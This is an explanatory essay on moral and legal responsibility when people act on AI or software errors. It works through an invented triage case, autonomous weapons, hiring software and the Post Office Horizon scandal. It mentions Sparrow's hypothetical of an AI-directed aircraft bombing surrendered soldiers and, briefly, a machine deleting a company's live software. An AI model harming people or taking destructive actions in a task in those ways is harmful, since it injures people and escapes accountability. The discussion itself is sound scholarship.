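# Who is responsible when people act on a machine's error

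## What is a responsibility gap, and how can one arise when a human makes the final decision?

A responsibility gap exists when blame for a harm seems called for but no one meets the conditions for deserving it. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn, and its use has widened since. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, apply it to medical software that makes an error while doing work people would otherwise do. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) applies it to group decisions that go wrong without any single member being responsible.

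The triage case is an invented example of the difficulty. A developer builds a tool that sorts arriving patients by urgency. A hospital board buys it and sets staffing levels, and a nurse confirms the tool's labels. In a 10-hour shift, the tool sorts 200 patients and marks 120 as low priority. Two of those 120 labels are wrong. The nurse confirms both, and one of the two patients dies.

The developer is a designer, meaning anyone who builds, trains or tests the machine. The board is a manager because it chose to use the machine and sets the staffing, training and rules for its use. The nurse is the operator, who receives the machine's output and acts on it or lets it stand. Together with the tool, they form a decision chain, the series of people and machines whose choices or outputs lead to one decision. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a psychology study of how laypeople assign blame,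 describes a fatal triage error to participants and asks them about a similar group: the system, a nurse, the hospital's IT staff and its board.

### The conditions for blame

The standard theories of responsibility set similar conditions. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) lists causality, intentionality, control and knowledge, and says that a theory will generally require most of these. These conditions presuppose agency, the ability to weigh reasons and answer for what one does. The people in the triage case have this ability but the tool does not, and the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski reports near-universal agreement that holding a machine responsible makes little sense. A person contributes causally to a harm if their act or omission helped to bring it about. All three parties did so, since the patient would not have waited with a wrong label if the developer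 had not built the tool, the board had not bought it or the nurse had refused the label.

Under the control condition, a person is responsible for what happened only if they could influence it in the relevant way. Matthias illustrates this with a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says we would not blame the technician or anyone else. Society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost.

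The epistemic condition requires that a person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. Nobody in the triage case knew that the label was wrong, so responsibility depends largely on who should have known. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a paper about people who supervise AI systems, treats three of the conditions as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility: causal power, suitable knowledge of the situation and control over one's own actions.

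Being blameworthy is different from being legally liable. A court can order a manufacturer to pay for the harm a faulty product did without finding that anyone behaved badly, and people can deserve blame for things no court would hold them liable for. A new liability rule could compensate the dead patient's family without settling who, if anyone, is to blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together.

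Responsibilities also differ in timing. After the death, people want to know who should answer for it, but before the shift began, the board already had a duty to staff the ward properly and the developer had a duty to test the tool. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) follows the literature on professional engineers in calling responsibility for past harm "passive" and duties about the future "active". Failing in an active duty does not always lead to harm, and harm can occur even when everyone did their duty.

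Whether responsibility gaps exist depends partly on an older dispute. On one view, facts about control and knowledge determine who is responsible, and feelings such as resentment are at best a fairly good guide to those facts. On the other, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson in 1962, our practice of holding one another responsible makes people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who takes Strawson's side and also believes in responsibility gaps. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a gap can exist only if there is some standard that our urge to blame can fail to meet.

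### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

Matthias starts from the ordinary rule for machines. If a machine works as its manual specifies, the person using it answers for what it does, and if it departs from the manual, the manufacturer does. So if you burn down your house with a candle that works properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the responsibility is the manufacturer's. The rule follows control. A manual describes what the machine will do, and this is what allows the user to control it. Matthias then argues that learning machines break the rule:

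1. The programmer of a conventional program writes each statement and can inspect and correct it. A neural network instead adjusts a large set of numerical weights in response to examples, and its maker can only test its behaviour from the outside. As techniques advance, programmers lose more and more control over the product.
2. The machine's behaviour depends less on its initial program and more on its surroundings, which the programmer cannot predict or control.
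3. To be useful in changing conditions, the machine must go on learning while in use. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
4. Human supervision is often impossible, because the machine has better information than the supervisor or because it runs too fast.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, since simpler ones cannot handle jobs like planetary exploration or automated diagnosis.

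He concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines' actions to assume responsibility for them, and that blaming the designer or operator would be unjust.

The argument is most open to attack on prediction. One of Matthias's examples is a learning elevator that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that particular wait, but could surely have foreseen that some waits would be long. Matthias accepts in a footnote that statistical prediction is possible, but replies that a figure such as 97% of elevators running close to their optimum does not guarantee against error and so does not help with responsibility. This reply seems too quick, because a developer can publish an error rate and a board can plan around it. Köhler and colleagues, cited in *In the loop, out of sync*, also hold that ordinary negligence and recklessness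 cover the vast majority of supposed gaps.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He starts from the premise that fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He then imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned. It had reasons for the bombing, though none that could justify it, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

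Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer of this risk, and an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk of a stray shell. Sparrow thinks this comparison works only as long as "autonomy" means that the weapon is somewhat unpredictable. Once the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and at some point punishing the officer becomes unfair.

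Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either. Holding something responsible makes sense only if punishing it does, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. No foreseeable weapon comes close to having that capacity. Using such weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame, and he concludes that deploying them is unethical.

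Much of this does not apply to a hospital. Medicine has no settled principle that someone must be answerable for every death, and the triage tool has very little autonomy in Sparrow's sense. Sparrow thinks machines with little or no autonomy play only a causal role, so if anyone is responsible, it is the person who put them in a position to do harm. On that view, the board would answer for the tool, and there might be no gap.

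### Four kinds of gap

Both arguments are about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is too narrow and divide the responsibility gap into four.

In a culpability gap, the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe, nobody can legitimately be blamed for a harm. An example is an avoidable road crash involving an automated driving system. The driver, the car manufacturer, the software suppliers and the regulator each have a good excuse, because none of them could individually have predicted or prevented the crash.

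People normally owe one another an explanation for their actions, and a moral accountability gap arises when they cannot give one. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a public accountability gap when the person who owes the explanation is a public official. They cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on private contractors who built welfare systems for some US states and then could not, or would not, disclose why those systems had failed.

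The active responsibility gap arises before any harm has happened, when the people who design, run or use a system are unaware of their duties towards others, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. For example, the manager of an IT company may sincerely believe that her products make life more comfortable for the public and that she has no duty to minimise any damage to people's privacy or well-being.

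One event can involve several of these. If an inquiry decided that the board was to blame for the death in the triage case, the nurse might still be unable to explain to the family why the tool had rated the patient as low priority. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Bureaucracies and corporations produced it long before, through what political theorists call the problem of many hands: so many people each contribute a little that no one of them is clearly at fault. This helps with a weakness in Matthias's argument. The triage tool might never change after delivery, in which case his third step would not apply to it, and the gap could still appear because the work is spread across a developer, a board and a nurse. (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable.)

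### A human in the loop

The usual remedy is to have a human make or approve the final decision. Writers on the subject classify systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as the nurse does in the triage case. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself and a person may intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved once the machine is running. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) mentions a fourth arrangement, human-in-command, in which people decide at a high level what the system does, much as the hospital board does.

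Having a human make the final decision seems like a complete answer because the nurse seems to meet all the conditions for responsibility. She is an agent, her confirmation is a cause of what happens, she can refuse, and she can look at the patient. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* also recommends having a human make the final decision when a company uses a recruitment system. The developers may have tested the system for bias and found none, and the company may have relied on an independent certificate, so it is hard to hold either of them even indirectly responsible for a discriminatory decision. A human who made the decision would be responsible for it. Even Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for each use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, although he expects military pressure to remove the human eventually.

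Matthias had already dismissed human checking as the "trivial solution". His example was a machine for diagnosing lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and he argued that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. That argument is too strong for a hospital that has nurses and buys a tool to save their time, but a weaker version still applies. If the nurse assessed every patient from scratch, the tool would save her no time, so the hospital gains from it only to the extent that she relies on it.

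Responsibility becomes hard to assign again when the person making the decision relies on a machine. Sparrow describes research on cockpit systems in which an AI interprets radar data and shows the pilot moving icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot uses those icons to decide whether to fire. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong, but leaves the question open. The same question applies to the nurse.

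The Source of the Error Problem is the difficulty of assigning blame when people act on a machine's error. The person who acts did not make the error, the machine is not an appropriate target for blame, and the designers may not have foreseen what went wrong.

Arguably, the nurse was there to catch such errors, so she had an oversight duty, which is a duty to monitor the machine's outputs and to correct or stop them when they are wrong. The Demandingness Problem is the objection that a duty to catch the machine's errors is too much to fairly ask of an individual. In the triage case, she could not know in advance which two of the 120 labels were wrong, so she would have had to check all of them to be sure of catching both errors.

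In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson imagines an extreme case in which a ship's gun must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The gun needs her continuous approval, so she is in the loop, but Simpson finds it "highly dubious" that she is responsible for any mistaken strike. He calls the arrangement exploitative because it would let the military hold her liable for decisions she had no time to make. The same doubt can arise without time pressure. When an AI recommends a plan that looks wrong by ordinary military standards, a commander may have plenty of time to decide but only the system's general record to go on.

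The nurse is better placed than Simpson's gunner. She can stop at any label, and she may have information that the tool lacks, because the patient is in the building. So she has some control, and could perhaps have known that the label was wrong. It is still unclear how much checking the hospital could fairly expect from her over ten hours.

The origin of the names "Source of the Error Problem" and "Demandingness Problem" is uncertain, and a short search found no text that uses either. Sparrow's pilot is a clear instance of the first problem, and Simpson's gunner comes close to the second.

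## Who is to blame when the error began in the machine?

Written out as an argument about the triage case, the Source of the Error Problem has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The patient died because the tool's output was wrong.
2. The tool is not a moral agent, so it is not to blame.
3. The nurse relied on the tool reasonably, so she is not to blame.
4. The developer could not have foreseen this error, so the developer is not to blame.
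5. Therefore, no one is to blame.

The argument leaves out the hospital board. Its conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that the board acted reasonably in buying the tool and staffing the ward. The board is easy to overlook because it was nowhere near the patient, and someone who starts from the faulty label naturally turns next to the person who confirmed it and the people who built the tool.

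### Testing the premises

The wrong label was a cause of the death if the nurse would have sent the patient in sooner with a correct one. But the tool mislabelled two patients that shift, and the other survived, perhaps because of a shorter queue, a relative who asked for help, or a slower illness. The output was therefore one cause among several, and anyone who accepts without qualification that the patient died because of it has already partly accepted that the death was a technical matter.

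Few people would call the tool a moral agent, but it is less clear what follows from this. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), who write about diagnostic software, reserve moral agency for humans because it requires autonomy and sentience, which AI systems lack. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) uses the same premise to argue against a responsibility gap. If an AI system is not an agent, people's control over it may become less direct but never ends, and the person who started it remains open to blame. On this view, Sparrow's commander is responsible for the autonomous weapon's mistake because the weapon would have done nothing if the commander had not activated it.

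This argument is less helpful in a hospital, where one person starts the machine and another makes the last decision. The hospital switched the tool on, but the nurse confirmed the label. The argument also shows only that pressing a start button makes someone a cause of what follows. Selling a car does too, and we don't blame car dealers for every crash. To blame the person who pressed the button, we would have to find something wrong with pressing it.

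The triage case does not give enough detail to tell whether the nurse relied on the tool reasonably. The tool was right about 118 of its 120 low-priority labels, which is a good reason to trust it in general. Whether she should have trusted it about this patient also depends on what she knew about the tool and what she could see for herself. Trusting the label was reasonable if he sat quietly with a sore wrist, but not if he was grey and struggling to breathe. A good record may even make such signs easier to miss, since *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes a tendency for people to become complacent when they oversee reliable systems.

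People who judge the nurse afterwards know which label was wrong, which she did not know when she acted. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that hindsight bias leads accident investigators to focus on what the operator did wrong instead of what it made sense to do at the time. It also repeats a lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that operator error is a product of the operator's environment. In the triage case the board created much of that environment, which is another reason not to leave it out when assigning blame.

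The premise about the developer is ambiguous, because "this error" could mean several things. The developer could not have known that the tool would mislabel this patient on this evening. But the developer might have known that it does badly with people who have heart attacks without chest pain, and must have known that it would sometimes be wrong. If blame required foreseeing the exact event, almost nobody would be to blame for an accident, including the manufacturer of Matthias's exploding candle. But every developer would be to blame for every error if foreseeing that something might go wrong were enough.

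The sensible standard is probably somewhere in between, with developers to blame if they could have foreseen this kind of error with decent testing. Sometimes they could not have. The Lamarr Institute points out that a recruitment system's bias may appear only for rare combinations of traits, such as a particular gender and race, and that it is unclear whether we can always detect such bias. A triage tool could have a similar weakness with, for instance, young women who have two uncommon conditions at once.

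### What "the source" means

The source of an error could be the place where it first shows, the earliest thing that went wrong, or the choice someone should have made differently. In the triage case, the error first shows in the label. The earliest thing that went wrong may have been a record that a clerk at another hospital filled in badly years before. The choice someone should have made differently may have been the board's decision to use the tool on a ward for which nobody had tested it.

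The Source of the Error Problem is persuasive partly because it treats the fact that the error first appeared in the machine as if it showed that nobody should have chosen differently. Whether it does show that depends on what kind of error it was.

| Kind of error | How it could happen in the triage case | The human choice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The training records include few elderly patients, or clerks labelled some patients wrongly | The developer chose the records and decided how carefully to check them |
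| Badly chosen goal | The tool predicts who would have got a hospital bed in the past, which is not the same as who needs help quickly | The developer chose what the tool would predict |
| Badly chosen threshold | The cut-off for "low priority" lets too many sick patients through | The developer or the board decided how many missed emergencies to accept in return for a shorter urgent queue |
| Programming mistake | The tool drops the last digit of a heart rate | The developer wrote the code and decided when to stop testing it |
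| Use outside the intended setting | A tool built for adults sorts children | The board chose where to use the tool, and the developer chose what warnings to give |
| Correct output misread | "Low priority" means that an hour's wait is safe, but the nurse thinks it means the whole evening | The nurse interpreted the label, the developer chose its wording and the board decided how much training to give |

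Several of these kinds of error also occur in military targeting. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), where "AWS" means autonomous weapons systems, Bo describes how the people who label training data and evaluate models can build bias into a system. She cites a study in which three facial recognition programs all recognised men's faces far more accurately than women's. Other errors come from assumptions, such as when some targeting systems treat regularly changing one's phone number as one of several signs that a person is a combatant. Bo also notes that an accuracy rate is measured on a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, which is a serious limitation in war.

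A badly chosen cut-off is a strange error because the tool may be working exactly as its developer intended. Suppose a stricter cut-off would have marked 100 patients as low priority instead of 120, and would have caught both mistakes. Then 18 patients who could safely have waited would also have joined the more urgent queue, and somebody else in that queue might have come to harm. Whoever sets the cut-off has to weigh these risks, and there may be no setting that everyone would accept. Bo says that states have not agreed on how much error to tolerate in an autonomous weapon either.

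When the nurse misreads a correct label, the machine has made no error, so the Source of the Error Problem does not arise. A newspaper might well report the death as an AI failure anyway.

An article on AIhub argues that talk of a system's "autonomous behavior" hides choices like the ones in the table. When a machine deletes a company's live software, people have already defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. This is a good reason to distrust any explanation that traces the error only to the machine. But a choice can contribute to an error without being a bad choice. The developer had to choose some set of records, and any set would have had gaps.

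### Linked errors in military targeting

The table gives each kind of error its own row, but one death can involve several. This is Bo's main argument against the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argued that autonomous weapons would be more accurate than soldiers. Heller accepted that nobody might be accountable for the weapons' mistakes, but said this would matter only if the accountability gap were larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. For example, when a soldier attacks a vehicle because he honestly believes it is an enemy tank, nobody has committed a crime.

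The comparison requires us to count machine errors and human errors separately. Bo thinks this is "increasingly difficult", because many states have people and military AI work together. Her example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to mark people as targets. According to a source quoted by *+972 Magazine*, staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. If Lavender marked the wrong man, it is hard to say whether his death was the system's error or that of the person who approved the bombing.

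Bo describes such errors as linked, and some of them as "forced". In a forced error, a person makes a mistake that may be the direct cause of the disaster, but earlier features of the system made the mistake inevitable. If the board gave the nurse so many patients that she could only glance at each label, her confirmation would be close to a forced error. Bo also quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who says that equipment errors, user errors, data errors and communication errors compound one another.

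Bo's evidence is limited. The 20-second figure comes from one unnamed source in a press report, and no court has yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. "Increasingly difficult" also does not mean impossible. Still, she gives a good reason to doubt both Heller's comparison and the premise that a faulty output alone caused the harm.

Her argument gives weaker support to the claim that we cannot assign blame. Two linked errors can still result from different people's choices. Someone decided that changing phone numbers was suspicious, and someone else decided that 20 seconds was long enough. Bo wants the law to trace such choices. She expects criminal law to focus more on failures of supervision and on the risks people knowingly took, and she worries that accountability will otherwise become so diffuse that it effectively disappears.

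### Does the nurse's decision break the chain?

The developer might say that the nurse was free to reject the label, so the death resulted from her decision and not from the tool's design. Lawyers call a later event that cuts off an earlier person's responsibility an intervening act. *Causation in the Law* (1959), the classic treatment by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, holds that a later human act has this effect when it is fully voluntary, meaning free, deliberate and informed. In one of its examples, a man throws away a lit cigarette and sets some bracken on fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

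Unlike the stranger with the petrol, the nurse did not know what harm she was doing. She confirmed the label freely and on purpose, but she did not know it was wrong, so on this test the chain from the developer to the death is unbroken. It would have broken if she had recognised the emergency and confirmed the label anyway out of spite. A nurse who confirmed labels without looking would be a harder case. She would be at fault, but she would not have known what she was doing to this patient, so it seems right to blame both her and a careless developer.

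Another common test is foreseeability. Bo expects causation in cases about autonomous weapons to depend on what the developer and the user could foresee, and warns that courts may be unable to apply the test to an opaque system. But the developer of the triage tool could easily foresee that nurses would follow it, as they did, because it built the tool for them to follow. Adding a confirmation button does not by itself make the person who presses it solely responsible.

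The opposite mistake is to say that the nurse's decision had nothing to do with the death. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) measures an operator's causal responsibility by how much she adds to what the automation already dictates. By this measure, an operator who rightly follows every alert adds nothing and has zero responsibility, although senior managers in the study thought such operators were much more responsible. Zero seems too low for the nurse, who could have refused the label and perhaps saved the patient. The paper argues more convincingly that putting a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes anything. If the nurse would have confirmed any label the tool produced, her presence made the process look safer without changing any outcome.

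### Instruments, experts and subordinates

People relied on fallible equipment and fallible colleagues long before AI, so it is tempting to decide the nurse's case by comparison.

If a thermometer reads two degrees too low and a nurse sends a feverish patient home, we blame whoever made the thermometer badly or failed to calibrate it. We blame the nurse only if the reading was obviously absurd. Matthias started from this ordinary rule, under which the user is responsible for a machine that works as specified. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls it the instrumental theory.

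But the triage tool may have been working as specified. Suppose the developer had stated that up to 2% of low-priority labels would be wrong. Two errors in 120 is about 1.7%, so the tool stayed within its limit, and under the rule the blame would pass to the nurse for errors she may have had no way to identify. A triage label is also harder to check than a thermometer reading, which a second thermometer can check in a minute. The label is a judgement about how long someone can safely wait, and there may be no sign that it was wrong until the patient gets worse.

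Relying on a mistaken expert is a closer comparison. If a consultant tells the nurse that a patient can wait, she is usually right to defer, because the consultant knows more than she does. If his advice was careless, the blame passes to him, but a tool cannot take the blame for its error. The nurse can also ask the consultant how sure he is, or whether he has noticed the patient's colour. Most tools can't answer such questions, and even one that gave reasons for its label could not have a duty to the patient.

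The tool could be compared to a mistaken subordinate, such as a trainee who sorts the patients and gives the nurse the list to sign. She is responsible for checking his work because she knows the job better than he does. Hospitals invite this comparison when they say that staff "supervise" an AI system. But a supervisor can tell a trainee what to look for, learn which cases he finds hard and keep him away from the busiest shifts, and a careless trainee would share the blame. The nurse did not choose the tool and cannot retrain it, and it may be better at sorting patients than she is.

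Of these, the expert is probably the best guide to how the nurse should have behaved but is a poor guide to who else is to blame.

### The negligence reply

Most real failures probably involve someone's carelessness, and careless people are to blame even if the machine they used was unpredictable. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2018) and several other philosophers have made this reply. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) develops it into a challenge to anyone who believes in such gaps.

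Königs imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. Once she sends it out, she cannot control it or predict with any precision what it will do. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly responsible, because she failed to use reasonable care. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known that the risk was high, or had wanted people to get hurt. If anything, her lack of control over the vehicle gave her more reason to be careful before sending it out.

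Königs concludes from this that a responsibility gap can arise only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. He calls this a plausibility constraint. Those who believe in responsibility gaps can reject the constraint, but then they have to say that a machine's autonomy excuses even negligent people, which is very implausible. If they accept it, they have to say which behaviour the machine's autonomy does excuse, and Königs thinks that nobody has done this.

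The reply would resolve many versions of the triage case. The developer would be to blame if it never tested the tool on patients over 80, and the board would be to blame if it cut the number of nurses based on a sales brochure, even if neither could have predicted which label would be wrong.

One objection is that negligence may not deserve blame. A negligent person, unlike a reckless one, did not have the risk in mind, and some philosophers doubt that we can blame people for a thought they failed to have. John Danaher, who writes about robots and punishment, holds that negligence is not enough for retributive blame. Königs replies that if negligence is blameless, it is blameless with ordinary machines too, so the machine's autonomy does not remove the blame. This reply defends his claim about autonomous machines, but if negligence is blameless, the patient's family would still have nobody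 to blame.

A more practical objection is that Königs deliberately sets aside the problem of many hands by having his engineer design, build and operate the vehicle alone. In a hospital, the developer may have done slightly too little testing, the board may have hired slightly too few staff, and the nurse may have been a bit tired. Together these small shortcomings could cause the death, even if nobody would call any of them negligent. Negligence therefore explains fewer cases than the lone engineer example suggests, though quite possibly still most of them.

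### Errors that remain after due care

Suppose instead that everybody did what they should. The developer tested the tool on many kinds of patient and published its error rate. The board ran a trial and staffed the ward assuming some labels would be wrong. The nurse looked at every patient. Two labels out of 120 could still be wrong, and those two patients might not have looked ill enough for her to notice the errors.

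*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) describes a military case. An automated system guards a base near the front line and picks out armed people who approach and show signs of hostile intent, such as avoiding roads or ignoring warnings. One night, villagers flee an attack across the fields towards the base, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and the system identifies them as a potential target. The commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming. The commander then asks human sentries to check, they confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire.

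Pacholska thinks that a commander could take every feasible precaution, follow the rules of engagement exactly and still attack civilians. International lawyers disagree about whether such an "honest and reasonable" mistake breaks the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants. She argues that this uncertainty in the laws of war predates AI. In the example, the sentries gave the commander a human check on the machine, but it failed because the villagers looked just as threatening to them.

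Königs does not deny that such cases exist, but they do not quite meet his challenge. He counts a case as a responsibility gap only if nobody is responsible because the machine is autonomous. People who took due care would be blameless with a conventional machine too, so these cases are not responsibility gaps by his definition. They are more like the sandstorm that wrecked Matthias's Mars vehicle, a loss we call an accident.

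On the broader definition of a responsibility gap, it matters whether blame still seems called for. It is easier to see why it might be in the hospital than on Mars, because the board chose to use a tool that it knew would get some labels wrong, whereas nobody chose the sandstorm. The board's decision may have been right, since nurses working alone might have missed more emergencies. Even so, a death like this was an expected result, and tracing the harm back to the decision to delegate is one way to include the board in an account of who is responsible.

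Due care also requires more as people learn how a tool fails. The first time the tool mislabels a certain kind of patient, the error may be nobody's fault. If nurses report the problem and the tool makes the same mistake a month later, the developer and the board can no longer say they could not have known.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The Source of the Error Problem can arise even when the machine does not learn. Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which began installing it in about September 1999. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, bugs in the software sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. These bugs were programming mistakes, in the table's terms, and the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists them with the years in which they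 occurred.

Postmasters, who run branches under contract, began to complain almost immediately. But from 2000 to 2013 the Post Office prosecuted postmasters and branch workers in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as evidence that the losses were real and that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain them. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. The Inquiry found that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands were held responsible for losses that did not exist. Williams also saw "a real possibility" of a causal connection between Horizon and the suicides of 13 people, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*.

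Courts began to overturn the convictions after about 555 claimants won their case against the Post Office in the High Court. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal dealt with the appeals of 42 former subpostmasters, and it later confirmed that it had quashed 39 of their convictions (Court of Appeal, 2021). According to Solicitors Journal's *Going postal*, the court quashed them because the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability or disclosed what it should have, so the defendants, including some who had pleaded guilty, had not had a fair trial.

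Horizon fits the beginning of the numbered argument, since its output was false and nobody thinks that accounting software is a moral agent. But the premises that excuse people do not hold. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses, so the designers already knew about the problem and did not need to foresee it. The Inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could make such errors. For practical purposes, the Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data was always accurate.

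The result was close to the reverse of a responsibility gap. The Post Office treated a machine's error as if a person had caused it, and blamed the people who worked most closely with the figures. McGuire and Renaud (2023) report in *Harm, injustice & technology* that the Post Office immediately assumed theft. It could assume this only because it had ruled out the software as the source of the error.

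McGuire and Renaud go further and argue that responsibility lies with the technology and with a system in which people trusted technology too much, as well as with human agents. This is plausible as an account of what caused the convictions, but as an account of blame it is hard to reconcile with the Inquiry's findings about what people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew. It would also suit those people by shifting some of the blame away from them.

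Which individuals are to blame, and for what, is still unsettled. The Inquiry has no power to determine civil or criminal liability. Its evidence on who knew what is due in later volumes, and Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that the five remaining volumes were still some months away. The police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Compensation has moved faster: about £1.73 billion had been paid to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

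Some of the people who acted on Horizon's errors may have been in the nurse's position. A juror who heard that the system was reliable, and heard nothing about its bugs, had little reason to doubt the figures and may have helped to convict an innocent person. It would be unfair to blame that juror. But the juror trusted the figures because other people gave a false assurance or withheld what they knew, so in this case those people may be to blame.

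## What must an operator know and be able to do before blame is fair?

Most people who act on a machine's output cannot look inside the software, and neither could a juror in a Horizon trial. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith (2022), who write about explainable AI, think this often excuses such people. On their view, a human in the loop can be to blame for a decision, but in many cases only if she can find out why the machine recommended it.

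### Access to the machine's reasons

Baum and colleagues start from the epistemic condition and conclude that a person is responsible for an action only under descriptions that she could have known to be true of it. Suppose a woman flicks a switch to turn on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. "Turning on the light" and "electrocuting the neighbour" both describe what she did, but she is responsible only for turning on the light, because she was in no position to know that she was electrocuting anyone.

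Their main example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses a program to assess job applicants. Because of a hidden bias, the program recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. Herbert reasonably believes the program is fair because an accreditation body has approved it, so he rejects her. He knows he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for discrimination. An explanation of the recommendation could change this. If the program showed that April's college, hobbies and postcode had counted most against her, Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black and check how the program rated similar candidates.

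Herbert's position is worse when he disagrees with the program. In a second version, he reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three because of her experience, grades, foreign language and work abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The program leaves her out of its top three. It may have made a mistake, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so he can't weigh the program's reasons against his own. Baum and colleagues say that whatever he decides will be arbitrary, since for all he knows he could wrong April by following the program or harm his company by overruling it. They conclude that he is not directly responsible for the decision.

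They add that if Herbert is kept in the loop without explanations, the program is pointless when he agrees with it, and when he disagrees, he loses the knowledge he needs to be responsible.

The first half of this is too quick. Two judgements that agree are better evidence than one, as long as they are independent. If a nurse and a triage tool each missed one emergency in ten, and their misses had nothing to do with each other, only one in a hundred would get past both. (In practice the nurse sees the tool's label before she decides, which makes independence unlikely.)

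The second half also seems too strong, because someone can be unsure who is right and still know which mistake would be worse. If a nurse thinks a patient looks ill and the tool marks him as low priority, she doesn't need the tool's reasons to know that putting him in the urgent queue unnecessarily usually does less harm than missing a heart attack. We could fairly blame her for confirming the label. The tool's record also helps her decide, though less than it appears to. If she had doubted ten of the 120 low-priority labels, and both errors were among those ten, the tool would have been wrong about one in five of the labels she doubted.

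So an operator can sometimes be to blame without knowing the machine's reasons. The argument works best where the two possible mistakes are about equally serious and the operator has no other way to tell which she is making, as may often be the case in hiring.

When operators do need an explanation, Baum and colleagues think the best kind is a reason explanation, which states what information the machine counted for and against its recommendation and how much weight each piece had. The operator can then find out where her reasons differ from the machine's. If Herbert thinks April has more experience than the program's data shows, he can check her CV. Herbert and the program may also treat the same facts differently. In one example, Herbert knows, and the program's data shows, that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The program treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree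 and counting against April's integrity. Herbert, who is unscrupulous, agrees that it cancels the degree's value but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If he learned only that the program would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he could not tell whether the bribe had cancelled a point in her favour, counted against her, or both.

### When the explanation is persuasive but wrong

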